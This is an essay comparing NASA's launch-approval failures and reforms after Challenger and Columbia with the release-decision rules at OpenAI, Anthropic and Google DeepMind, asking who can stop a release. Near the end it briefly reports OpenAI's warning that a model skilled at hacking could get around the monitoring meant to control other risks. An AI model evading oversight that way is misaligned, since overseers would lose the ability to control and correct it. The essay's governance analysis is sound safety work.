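# AI release decisions compared with NASA flight readiness: who can say no

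## Challenger, 1986: how NASA approves a launch, and how the burden of proof was reversed

NASA uses a flight readiness review to decide whether a spacecraft may fly. Each party responsible for a part of the mission certifies that its part is ready, and a senior official then approves the launch. Similarly, AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test a new model for dangerous capabilities and compare the results with their own written policies before deciding whether to release it. In both cases, there is a schedule that some people want to keep. How much protection either process gives depends on who can say no and what that person has to prove. The burden of proof may fall on those who want to go ahead, who must then show that it is safe, or on those who want to stop, who must show that it is unsafe.

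NASA's procedure failed on January 28, 1986, when the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into flight 51-L. All seven people aboard died. A joint in the right-hand solid rocket booster had leaked hot gas past the two rubber O-rings that should have sealed it. That June, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers, named the decision to launch as a contributing cause of the accident.

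### The flight readiness review

The review climbs through four levels of management, from the contractors at the bottom to NASA headquarters at the top.

| Level | Who held it in January 1986 | What happened there |
|---|---|---|
| IV | Contractors; for the booster motors, Morton Thiokol of Utah | Each contractor certified in writing that its hardware was ready to fly |
| III | NASA project managers; for the boosters, Lawrence Mulloy and his superior Stanley Reinartz at Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama | Project managers received the contractors' certificates and reviewed their own element |
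| II | The Shuttle program manager, Arnold Aldrich, at Johnson Space Center in Houston | Each project endorsed that it had finished manufacture, assembly, test and checkout |
| I | The Associate Administrator for Space Flight, Jesse Moore, at headquarters | Moore chaired the final review, about two weeks before launch |

Forty-eight hours before launch, a Mission Management Team takes over. It meets the day before launch to close any open items and hear about new problems. On paper, the burden of proof lies with those who want to fly, because everyone who signs is stating that something is ready.

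Challenger's Level I review took place on January 15, and on January 23 Moore declared the flight ready, subject to some remaining work. The Commission went through several inches of review paperwork and found no mention of the O-ring problem.

NASA kept the certificate after the Shuttle but narrowed it. On commercial crew flights, where NASA buys rides on privately owned spacecraft, its engineers certify only the safety of flight, and only where they have reviewed data, according to Kennedy's *Balancing Public & Private Partnerships for Future Human Spaceflight* (2018).

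### Waivers and launch constraints

NASA had formal ways to fly with a known fault. One was a waiver, which gave permission to proceed although a stated requirement was not met. The Shuttle program required nearly every subsystem to be fail-safe, meaning that the crew could still end the mission safely after one failure in it. The booster joint had a second O-ring as a backup, so in 1980 NASA listed the joint as "Criticality 1R", the category for redundant parts whose complete failure could kill the crew. Tests then persuaded managers at Marshall that the metal of the joint flexed apart under pressure and could leave the second ring out of contact with the surface it had to seal. In December 1982 they changed the listing to "Criticality 1", which meant that they no longer counted the second ring as a backup.

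The joint now violated the fail-safe rule and needed a waiver. Michael Weeks, an official at headquarters, signed one on March 28, 1983, a week before the next Shuttle flight. Aldrich told the Commission that NASA had approved the waiver so that this flight could go ahead, but Weeks denied any connection.

A launch constraint marks an open problem as serious enough to hold the next launch until somebody fixes it or gives a good reason why it will not recur. Mulloy imposed one in July 1985, after inspectors found that hot gas on flight 51-B had burned 0.171 inches into the primary ring of a nozzle joint and damaged the backup ring. Engineers had predicted a burn of at most 0.070 inches. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. NASA's rules required his office to report it to Level II, but neither Aldrich nor Moore ever heard of it.

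By the time of the Challenger review, the constraint was no longer in Marshall's tracking system. Thiokol had proposed closing the problem, and Marshall staff had recorded it as closed, which Mulloy said was a mistake. When Rogers asked the Thiokol engineer Brian Russell why he had proposed closing a problem that his team was still trying to fix, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it."

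The same manager could therefore impose the condition and lift it, while running the project that it would have delayed.

### The teleconference of January 27

High winds stopped a launch attempt on January 27, and NASA rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning, when the temperature was forecast to be about 26°F. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been 53°F.

Thiokol raised the matter with Marshall in a first call at 5:45 that evening. Reinartz's deputy, Judson Lovingood, thought the company was recommending a delay and urged Reinartz to alert Aldrich. Reinartz thought he had heard only questions. He later confirmed to the Commission that the decision not to take the issue to Level II was his.

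The main call began at 8:45, with 34 people at three sites. Thiokol's engineers were worried that the rings would seal too slowly in the cold. At ignition the joint opens slightly, and the ring has to spring outward and fill the gap within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber is stiffer and slower to respond. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared using it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. His main evidence was the 53°F flight of January 1985, after which inspectors had found jet-black grease behind the primary ring in both boosters, a sign that hot gas had got past. In Thiokol's 1985 bench tests, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the moving metal, a ring at 75°F lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and a ring at 50°F had not regained it after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

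A flight at 75°F weakened the case, because gas had leaked past a ring on that flight too. Boisjoly insisted that the cold flight looked much worse, but when somebody asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

NASA's own flight records contained stronger evidence, but nobody at NASA or Thiokol had assembled it. The managers on the call compared only the flights that had shown damage, and among those the temperatures looked random. The Commission later included the undamaged flights and found O-ring damage on all four flights at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer.

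Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, gave the company's recommendation not to launch below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. He said such a rule might force NASA to wait until April. Some data supported him. In two tests at 30°F, a full-size ring had sealed in time, though in a test fixture and not in a real joint.

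Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing until, by Boisjoly's account, they could see that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, said it had to be a management decision and told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat." Four managers made the decision among themselves. Thiokol came back on the line at about 11 p.m. and recommended launch, arguing that the primary ring could withstand three times the worst erosion seen so far and that the backup would seal if the primary did not. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and no one spoke.

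Challenger lifted off at 11:38 the next morning. The Commission's table lists the joint temperature as 31°F, 22 degrees below the previous coldest. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* gives the temperature at liftoff as 36°F.

### How the burden of proof moved

Boisjoly told the Commission that a colleague had summed up the meeting best by saying that "it was up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe. Lund, who had changed his vote, said Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to Marshall, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He added that he should have noticed the switch but did not.

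Reversing the burden of proof decided the outcome because the engineers' evidence was inconclusive. Nobody could show whether the joint would seal at 31°F. Under the usual rule, that uncertainty would have stopped the launch, but under the reversed rule it allowed the launch to go ahead. Proving that the joint would fail was close to impossible in any case. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the seals had held even on Challenger, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

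Mulloy could reasonably ask for an argument from anyone who wanted a new launch rule, because an organization that rewrites its rules whenever someone is worried will seldom launch. But the launch criteria did not mention joint temperature, and Mulloy treated that omission as permission. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior man at the launch site, argued that night that the motor was qualified only down to 40°F, and that flying below a tested range was itself a violation. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the bulk of the propellant, which stays warm for days. When he later testified, the coldest test he could name of the rings with their shielding putty was at 40°F.

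Something similar happened the next morning, when Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight because of ice on the launch pad. Its engineering chief never said "no-go," and Aldrich, who polled the company's representatives, took this as a reservation rather than a refusal. The Commission agreed that Rockwell had been ambiguous, but still faulted NASA for appearing to require a contractor to prove that launching was unsafe.

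Hardy's remark about the contractor's advice shows that Thiokol held a veto that night, in practice if not by rule. Thiokol used it, then gave it up within about an hour. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer", but Mason testified that NASA's comments had made little difference to him. Either way, Thiokol's executives had the power to stop the launch, and the engineers who had reasons to stop it had no vote.

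### Who never heard

The decision stayed at Level III. Late that night Mulloy and Reinartz called Aldrich about rough seas in the booster recovery area but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy explained that no launch criterion had been violated and no waiver was needed, so the matter belonged to his level, which had resolved it. Moore, Aldrich, launch director Gene Thomas and the head of Kennedy Space Center all told Rogers they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said he would not have launched below 53°F had he known.

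Nobody from NASA's safety staff took part either. No one had invited them to the teleconference, and they had no seat on the Mission Management Team. The Commission noticed that no witness had mentioned them in hours of testimony, and titled its chapter on the subject "The Silent Safety Program." It attributed the silence to the way NASA was organized. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director who oversaw hardware development. At headquarters, the Chief Engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on Shuttle reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. In 1983, Johnson's own safety director had proposed the change that ended most reporting of Level III problems to Level II.

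### Vaughan's account

The Commission described managers who kept bad news from the people above them. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that the launch was a disastrous mistake that misconduct does not explain. She had looked for broken rules, but as she describes in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, after years of reading flight readiness documents she came to believe that what she had taken for violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules."

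Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. A part behaves in a way its design does not allow. Engineers examine the damage, calculate that the part could have survived more damage, and accept it, which sets a precedent for the next case. In her chapter in *NASA Cultures* (2006), Vaughan adds that the warnings seldom looked like warnings at the time, because a damaged flight would be followed by a clean one, or damage came so often that it began to look normal. The readiness review was meant to catch this pattern but instead "ratified it."

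Much of the best evidence for her account is in the Commission's own report, in which Feynman called the reasoning about O-ring damage "a kind of Russian roulette." The designers had expected no O-ring erosion. When it appeared on the second Shuttle flight, in 1981, Marshall did not bring it to the next Level I review. After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at worst and cited a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. Level I accepted that margin of about 5 percent. After the cold flight of January 1985, an 18-page analysis named low temperature as a factor, but by the time it reached headquarters it had been reduced to a single chart that omitted temperature. Erosion then reached 0.171 inches on flight 51-B. Marshall blamed a leak test run at a pressure too low to expose a bad seal, and raised the pressure.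 The higher pressure blew holes in the protective putty, and 88 percent of later flights had damage in the nozzle joint.

Vaughan's claim about rule-breaking looks too strong in at least one place, since the Commission cites the exact paragraph that required Marshall to report the launch constraint. But the Commission also found that NASA's reporting rules were scattered across many documents and that people disagreed about which applied. On the night of the decision, Mulloy could correctly say that no written criterion prohibited the launch. Vaughan agrees with the Commission that the engineers had to show the flight was unsafe, a reversal of normal practice. In her view, after years of official acceptance, the managers already believed that O-ring erosion was a tolerable risk, so anyone who disagreed had to overturn a settled finding.

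### A stronger veto, or control of the standard

If the Commission's reading is right, the remedy is to get objections to people who can act on them, and to give safety staff the standing to object. The Commission recommended a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. The office's head would report to NASA's Administrator. The case for this remedy rests heavily on officials who said, after the accident, that they would have stopped the launch had they known. Marshall's director, William Lucas, had learned at 5 a.m. of the initial recommendation not to launch and did not act on it. He acknowledged that a week of testimony had changed his view.

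Headquarters did learn of the problem in August 1985, when Thiokol and Marshall briefed it on every instance of O-ring erosion to date and recommended that the Shuttle keep flying while they looked for a fix. The Shuttle kept flying, although the Commission later judged the briefing detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight. A safety officer with a veto who applied the same standard would probably have let it fly too, because by then the standard permitted erosion.

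The difficulty Vaughan describes calls for a different remedy. Someone outside the project has to control the standard, so that the managers responsible for the schedule cannot loosen it one flight at a time. The Columbia accident investigators proposed such a body in 2003. Independence alone would not have been enough in 1986. NASA already had an outside panel of safety advisers, set up after the Apollo fire of 1967, but the Commission found no sign that it had ever examined the booster joint. Vaughan points out that the agency's internal safety staff could not run their own tests and depended on the project's engineers to tell them which problems were serious.

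## Columbia, 2003: the independent technical authority and how it was tested

NASA lost a second Shuttle on February 1, 2003, when Columbia broke apart while returning from flight STS-107, killing all seven people aboard. Eighty-two seconds after launch, a 1.67-pound piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing, which let in hot gas during re-entry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) concluded in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

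### How foam became acceptable

The Shuttle's design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the orbiter, but it shed foam anyway. After Columbia's first flight, in 1981, technicians had to replace more than 300 heat-resistant tiles. Of the 79 flights for which NASA had pictures by 2003, 65 showed foam loss. The orbiters kept landing safely, and engineers and managers came to treat the damage as something to repair between flights, much as their predecessors had accepted O-ring erosion.

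Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a thick wedge of foam where the front of the orbiter attached to the tank. The ramp lost foam on about one flight in ten. NASA classed such a loss as an "In-Flight Anomaly", which meant somebody had to fix the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. After the first known loss, in 1983, managers closed the anomaly because technicians had repaired the orbiter's tiles, and there was nothing in the paperwork about correcting the cause.

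In October 2002, foam from the same ramp hit one of the boosters. The group that examined launch photographs recommended declaring an anomaly. A program board chaired by the Shuttle program manager, Ron Dittemore, declined, although NASA had declared one for every earlier loss of bipod foam it knew of. The board instead gave the tank project an "action" to find the cause, with a deadline after the next launch. That deadline was later postponed until after Columbia's flight. The CAIB suspected the schedule had influenced the decision, because managers were trying to keep the launch date for Node 2, a section of the International Space Station.

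At the next flight readiness review, on October 31, the tank project's slides described the tank as "safe to fly with no new concerns," partly on the false grounds that the ramp's design had not changed. NASA's headquarters safety office put the chance that foam would stay on that area at 99 percent, but its calculation left out three known losses. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the office, questioned the project's reasoning, and the review changed the label from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk." The Shuttle flew. Because the foam loss was classed only as an action, the rules did not require anyone to raise it at Columbia's own readiness review, and nobody did.

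### The requests for pictures

Analysts saw the foam strike on film the day after Columbia's launch. NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team to estimate the damage. Without a picture of the wing, the team used a computer model called Crater, but the foam was 400 times larger than the objects Crater was designed to handle.

The engineers wanted the Defense Department to photograph the orbiter from the ground or from a satellite. On January 21 the team's co-chair, Rodney Rocha, wrote to a manager in his own engineering directorate, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" Two other requests had reached the managers Wayne Hale and Lambert Austin, and by the next morning the military had begun to prepare. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, then asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures. They said no, and NASA cancelled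 its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it.

Ham never asked the Debris Assessment Team itself. Notes from that day record her as saying that "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it." The CAIB later described a rescue and repair plan that might have saved the crew. A headquarters safety manager also called O'Connor, the agency's most senior safety official, about the pictures, and he said he would defer to Shuttle management.

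In its chapter on organizational causes, the CAIB found that managers had left the team to prove that the damage was dangerous "without the very images that would permit such a determination." It wrote that operations must be proved safe, and that NASA had "inverted this burden of proof." Thiokol's engineers had too little data to convince their managers in 1986. The Columbia engineers were in a worse position because they needed their managers' permission to collect the data.

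### Safety staff on the program's payroll

After Challenger, NASA created the headquarters safety office that the Rogers Commission had asked for, but without direct authority over safety staff at the field centers. The programs those staff were supposed to check paid for most of their work, so how much safety support a program received depended partly on how much it chose to buy. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended central funding, but NASA never adopted it.

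One official at Johnson Space Center represented the center, the Shuttle program and headquarters in safety matters, and before each launch he led a safety review that covered his own work. Headquarters signed the certificate of flight readiness, but its safety office could not do its own detailed analyses. According to the CAIB, safety staff could therefore either rubber-stamp the program's conclusions or argue against people who almost always had more information.

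### What the CAIB recommended

The CAIB looked for organizations that had managed similar dangers well, mainly the US Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, and Naval Reactors, which runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion and had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. In both, the managers responsible for cost and schedule do not control the technical requirements and cannot waive them. The CAIB found no such separation in the Shuttle program, where the same managers controlled schedule, cost, safety, technical requirements and waivers. The comparison is only suggestive, since submarines and Shuttles are very different machines, and the CAIB acknowledged differences in size and mission.

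Recommendation R7.5-1 was to transfer the last two from them to an independent technical authority. The table lists most of the authority's duties alongside what the CAIB had found in the Shuttle program.

| Duty of the authority | What had happened before |
|---|---|
| Develop and maintain technical standards for all Shuttle projects and elements | The program kept flying a tank that violated its debris requirement |
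| Grant all waivers of those standards, as the only body with that power | Of 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the Shuttle, 3,233 had waivers, and more than a third of the waivers had gone ten years without review |
| Analyze trends and risks in subsystems, systems and the whole enterprise | NASA had overlooked two earlier bipod losses, which turned up only when the CAIB had it search its old film |
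| Own the systems for analyzing failure modes and reporting hazards | Nobody updated the hazard report on debris after the strike of October 2002 |
| Conduct integrated hazard analysis, which covers how the parts affect each other | From 2001 the program required its contractor to analyze hazards only within each subsystem |
| Decide what is and is not an anomalous event | Dittemore's board decided that the October 2002 foam loss was not one |
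| Independently verify launch readiness | The program controlled both the engineering and the safety work behind the readiness certificate |

The authority would also approve the terms for recertifying the aging Shuttle. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost."

A second recommendation, R7.5-2, would give the headquarters safety office its own resources and direct authority over the whole Shuttle safety organization. The CAIB wanted both changes because a safety office that only checks other people's work has to accept the standard they are working to. In Naval Reactors, the engineers who own the requirements are also responsible for safety.

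R7.5-1 does not explicitly give the authority a veto over a launch. A task force supported by the RAND Corporation had proposed a veto in 2002, a "third key" held by an independent safety body. The CAIB called that idea imperfect, but agreed that an independent body should be able to shut down flight preparations. It did not explain what should happen if the head of NASA disagreed.

Together with the finding on the burden of proof, the recommendations can be reduced to six tests for any organization that decides whether something dangerous is ready:

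1. People outside the project set the safety standards.
2. Only those people can grant a waiver.
3. They decide what counts as a warning sign, and can do their own analysis.
4. They verify readiness for themselves and can stop the launch.
5. Their funding does not come from the project, and they have no responsibility for its schedule or cost.
6. Those who want to go ahead have to show that it is safe.

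### What NASA built

The CAIB predicted that people inside NASA would resist its changes, but NASA's first version followed the recommendation fairly closely. NASA made its chief engineer the independent technical authority, and he delegated that authority to senior engineers called technical warrant holders. Each warrant holder controlled the standards for one discipline or system and ruled on requests for exceptions.

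Michael Griffin, who became NASA's Administrator in April 2005, soon replaced this version with technical authorities spread through the agency's centers. There are now three, for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medicine. Their representatives work alongside each project but report through a separate chain of command, and the project does not fund them. Project managers still make the decisions, but when a decision involves a safety risk, the relevant technical authority must agree that the risk is acceptable before the manager formally accepts it. If the risk is to human life, the people who will bear it must also consent.

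Anyone who disagrees with a decision can file a formal dissent. The two sides write down the facts and their positions, and the dispute goes up through both the management and technical chains until someone resolves it, as far as the Administrator if necessary.

In some ways this arrangement is better than what the CAIB asked for. It applies to all of NASA's spaceflight programs, whereas R7.5-1 concerned only the Shuttle. The technical authorities also work close enough to a project to know its hardware, which the safety staff of 1986 often did not. The arrangement does well on the fifth test, because the authorities have their own funding and no schedule to keep. It has more trouble with the first two, because no single independent body owns all the standards and waivers, and some requirements belong to the programs themselves. On the fourth test, a technical authority can withhold its agreement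 and force a decision to a higher level, but the person at the top is also responsible for NASA's budget and schedule.

### STS-121: two votes against and a launch

In July 2005, the Shuttle Discovery made the first flight after the Columbia accident, and a one-pound piece of foam came off its tank. NASA removed the part the foam had come from but kept the ice-frost ramps, which are foam covers over 37 metal fittings on the tank. Engineers tried a new ramp design, but it failed in the wind tunnel, so NASA planned to fly Discovery again on STS-121 with the old design.

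The largest piece known to have come off an ice-frost ramp weighed 0.09 pounds. Computer models suggested that pieces of up to 0.2 pounds could break away, and that one of these could destroy the orbiter if it hit the wrong place at the wrong time. Engineers rated the risk "probable/catastrophic", meaning that a disaster was likely over about 100 flights. NASA planned about 17 more flights. According to *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006), no Shuttle had ever flown with a system that NASA formally classed as an unacceptable risk.

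The two-day flight readiness review ended on June 17, 2006. O'Connor, still NASA's safety chief, had deferred before, but this time he voted "no-go," as did the chief engineer, Chris Scolese. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) reported that a joint propulsion engineering group from three NASA centers also voted "no-go" and warned that a "catastrophic outcome could easily happen in the life of the program." Griffin decided to launch despite these objections.

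O'Connor and Scolese signed the certificate, adding by hand that they were no-go but did not object to the flight. O'Connor told reporters that he distinguished between losing the vehicle and losing the crew. He thought the risk to the vehicle was "just barely into the unacceptable risk area", because the crew might not be able to repair a large hole. But the crew could inspect the orbiter in space and, if necessary, wait on the station for a rescue. Scolese wanted to fix the ramps first, but he accepted the launch for the same reason. O'Connor did not appeal because the appeal would have gone to Griffin, who had been in the room and already accepted the risk.

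Griffin gave his reasons at a press conference that day, recorded in SpaceRef's *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)* (2006). He doubted that the risk was "probable", since 114 flights had carried these ramps and the ramps had caused neither of the two Shuttle losses. The models predicted more damage than NASA had seen, so he thought they were too pessimistic. He also wanted a replacement that was certain to be better, and believed NASA needed flight data to design one.

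His other argument was about schedule. The Shuttle would retire in 2010 whether or not the station was finished, so a delay in 2006 would push more flights into the last year or two, when the pressure would be worse. He was willing to risk the vehicle to avoid that, though he said he would move to end the program if NASA lost another Shuttle. The safety chief and the chief engineer, he said, "are not paid to worry about schedule risk 4 years in the future." He regarded their views as advice and argued that NASA would have no use for an Administrator if a launch needed everyone's agreement.

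Managers had earlier let past flights reassure them about O-rings and foam, and Griffin reasoned in a worryingly similar way when he treated the lack of accidents as evidence against his engineers' rating. The rescue plan also had a weakness, because the Shuttle that would fetch the crew had the same ramps. O'Connor conceded that launching it would have been a hard decision.

Even so, the process had improved much since 2003. Hale, who had tried to get pictures of Columbia's wing, was now the Shuttle program manager. He put the ramps at the top of the risk chart because he thought the risk was too large for a program manager to accept alone. In 2002 Dittemore's board had kept a foam problem inside the program by declining to call it an anomaly, but in 2006 the program called the ramp problem unacceptable, which sent it to the Administrator. The objectors put their votes in writing, and two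 days later NASA published a statement from them.

The system therefore got objections to the person in charge, which the Rogers Commission had most criticized NASA for failing to do. But STS-121 also showed that NASA did not have the authority described in R7.5-1. The CAIB wanted someone with no stake in the schedule to decide whether the Shuttle could fly outside its technical standards. Instead, Griffin decided, and the schedule was one of his reasons for launching. O'Connor and Scolese could make him decide openly, but they could not stop him. They were willing to accept the launch, which makes the case less troubling but also means that STS-121 never tested what would have happened if they had thought the crew was in danger. Discovery launched on July 4 and landed safely, but one safe flight is little evidence about a risk that engineers had estimated over 100 flights.

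### Artemis II, 2026

NASA accepted another known fault when it sent four astronauts around the Moon on Artemis II in April 2026. On the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022, the Orion capsule's heat shield had lost material in more than 100 places, which the NASA Office of Inspector General (2024) listed among significant risks to a crew. Engineers concluded that gas had built up inside the shield and blown pieces off. The next capsule already had the same kind of shield, and replacing it would have taken at least 18 months, so managers kept it and changed the re-entry path (Spaceflight Now, *NASA confident Artemis 2 heat shield will protect crew during re-entry*). An independent review team agreed. One of its members, the former astronaut Danny Olivas, called it "a deviant heat shield" in a January interview but considered the risk acceptable (KEYT). Another former astronaut, Charles Camarda,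 thought NASA did not understand the failure. The new Administrator, Jared Isaacman, invited both men to meet NASA's engineers on January 8, 2026. By Camarda's account in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (2026), Isaacman opened the meeting by saying the decision was final, and Camarda was not allowed to present his case. At the readiness review in March, the associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, asked for dissenting views, and the review ended with a poll of "go" (KWBU, 2026). The crew returned safely on April 10. Paul Hill, who had led the independent review, later reported that the shield had lost material in about nine places (quoted in *SLS Raumschiff ORION Update-74*). That is good evidence against Camarda's prediction that the new path would make little difference, but weaker evidence that the risk was small beforehand, since even a heat shield engineer who put the chance of failure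 between one in five and one in 50 had expected the mission to succeed (Scientific American, *NASA's Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*).

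## The written rules at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind: who may stop a release

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each decide on releases under a policy that the company wrote and can change. In it, the company lists the capabilities it considers dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and promises stronger safeguards for any model that has them.

### OpenAI: from the Safety Advisory Group to the board

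The models behind ChatGPT go through the steps in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in improving AI itself. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in one of them could make an existing danger significantly worse, so it needs sufficient safeguards before release. A "Critical" model could create a danger without precedent, and it needs safeguards even while OpenAI is still developing it. A release takes up to five steps:

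1. OpenAI staff test the model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which consists of leaders from different parts of the company.
2. The SAG judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper tests.
3. If the model has crossed one, the SAG reads a second report, on the planned safeguards, and recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.
4. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes the go/no-go decision and accepts whatever risk remains.
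5. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review the decision, and the board may reverse it.

The CEO or the CEO's delegate also appoints the SAG's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. The CEO or delegate can decide without the SAG, because OpenAI did not want the group to be able to "filibuster."

The SAG can therefore object to a release but not stop it, like O'Connor and Scolese before STS-121. It is weaker than NASA's technical authorities in one respect, because its members owe their seats to the person they advise. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the Future of Life Institute, a safety nonprofit, had seven outside experts grade nine companies, recommended that OpenAI take away its leadership's power to override the SAG. The SAG does have an advantage over Thiokol's engineers, because its objections go straight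 to the person who decides. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation.

The SSC is a stronger check. OpenAI had earlier given it authority, together with the full board, to delay a release over safety concerns. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public mission) controlled by the original nonprofit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California set conditions for allowing the change. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) sets out the Delaware terms. The SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit and can halt a release even where OpenAI's own thresholds would permit it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not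 shareholders' financial interests.

On paper, the SSC's power goes further than anything NASA set up, because the SSC can overrule the person in charge even when nobody has broken a rule. It has also used that power; Kolter has testified that it formally requested two delays.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan, doubts that the SSC can do the job in practice. The SSC's members are part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff assigned to oversee the company. Apart from Kolter, every member of the nonprofit's board also sat on the company's board, so directors were largely overseeing themselves. The agreements required a second director who serves only the nonprofit by late October 2026. Christiano, an alignment researcher, may have filled that seat. He announced on September 9, in *Personal statement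 on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the SSC.

The nonprofit also has a financial interest in growth, because it holds a warrant that gives it more shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) warned that this could bias the SSC toward speed, a bias that the CAIB's fifth test is meant to prevent.

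### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) ties the safeguards a model needs to its capabilities. Under the October 2024 version, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the safeguards were sufficient, and told the board before going ahead. The policy also committed Anthropic to pause if safeguards fell behind the models' capabilities. Anthropic weakened that commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change, though its panel still gave Anthropic the highest grade for its safety framework, a B-minus. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own, and that some companies had made a pause depend on what competitors do.

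The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted to take control of requirements like a pause commitment away from people with a schedule to keep. Anthropic controlled its own pause commitment, so it could loosen it.

Anthropic's board is less closely tied to its investors than most. Fortune described the arrangement in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026), after the company filed to go public that October. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. The trust is more financially independent than OpenAI's nonprofit, but its main power is to choose directors, so it would have to act through them to stop a particular model.

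Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards have made a model's risk acceptable. The February 2025 version required a corporate governance body to find the case adequate before general release. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the executives. It recommended that the company appoint an executive risk officer and commission independent audits.

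### The CAIB's tests applied

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the safety requirements | The CEO or a delegate, advised by the SAG | The company | The company |
| Who grants waivers | The framework has no waiver procedure; the CEO or a delegate accepts remaining risk | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer judge the safeguards (2024 version) | A governance body judges the safety case (2025 version) |
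| Who pays, appoints and can dismiss the safety staff | The company; the CEO or a delegate appoints the SAG | The company | The company |
| Whose signature a release needs | The CEO or a delegate; the SSC can halt it | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer (2024 version) | A governance body, not clearly independent of executives |

The SSC brings OpenAI close to meeting the CAIB's fourth test, the power to stop a launch. OpenAI fails the first two tests because the person responsible for the business can also change the standard and accept the risk. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version of the framework was coming. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time and judged its own new safeguards sufficient, although the framework still contained no standard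 for Critical safeguards.

### Who employs the safety staff

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) says that senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report. OpenAI said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

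In both accounts, different people handle different risks. The CAIB criticized the Shuttle program for analyzing hazards only within each subsystem, and AI risks overlap too. OpenAI warns that a model skilled enough at hacking could get around the monitoring OpenAI relies on to control every other risk. Jain and the SAG can still look at the risks together, and the reorganization matters less if they have the time and staff to do it.

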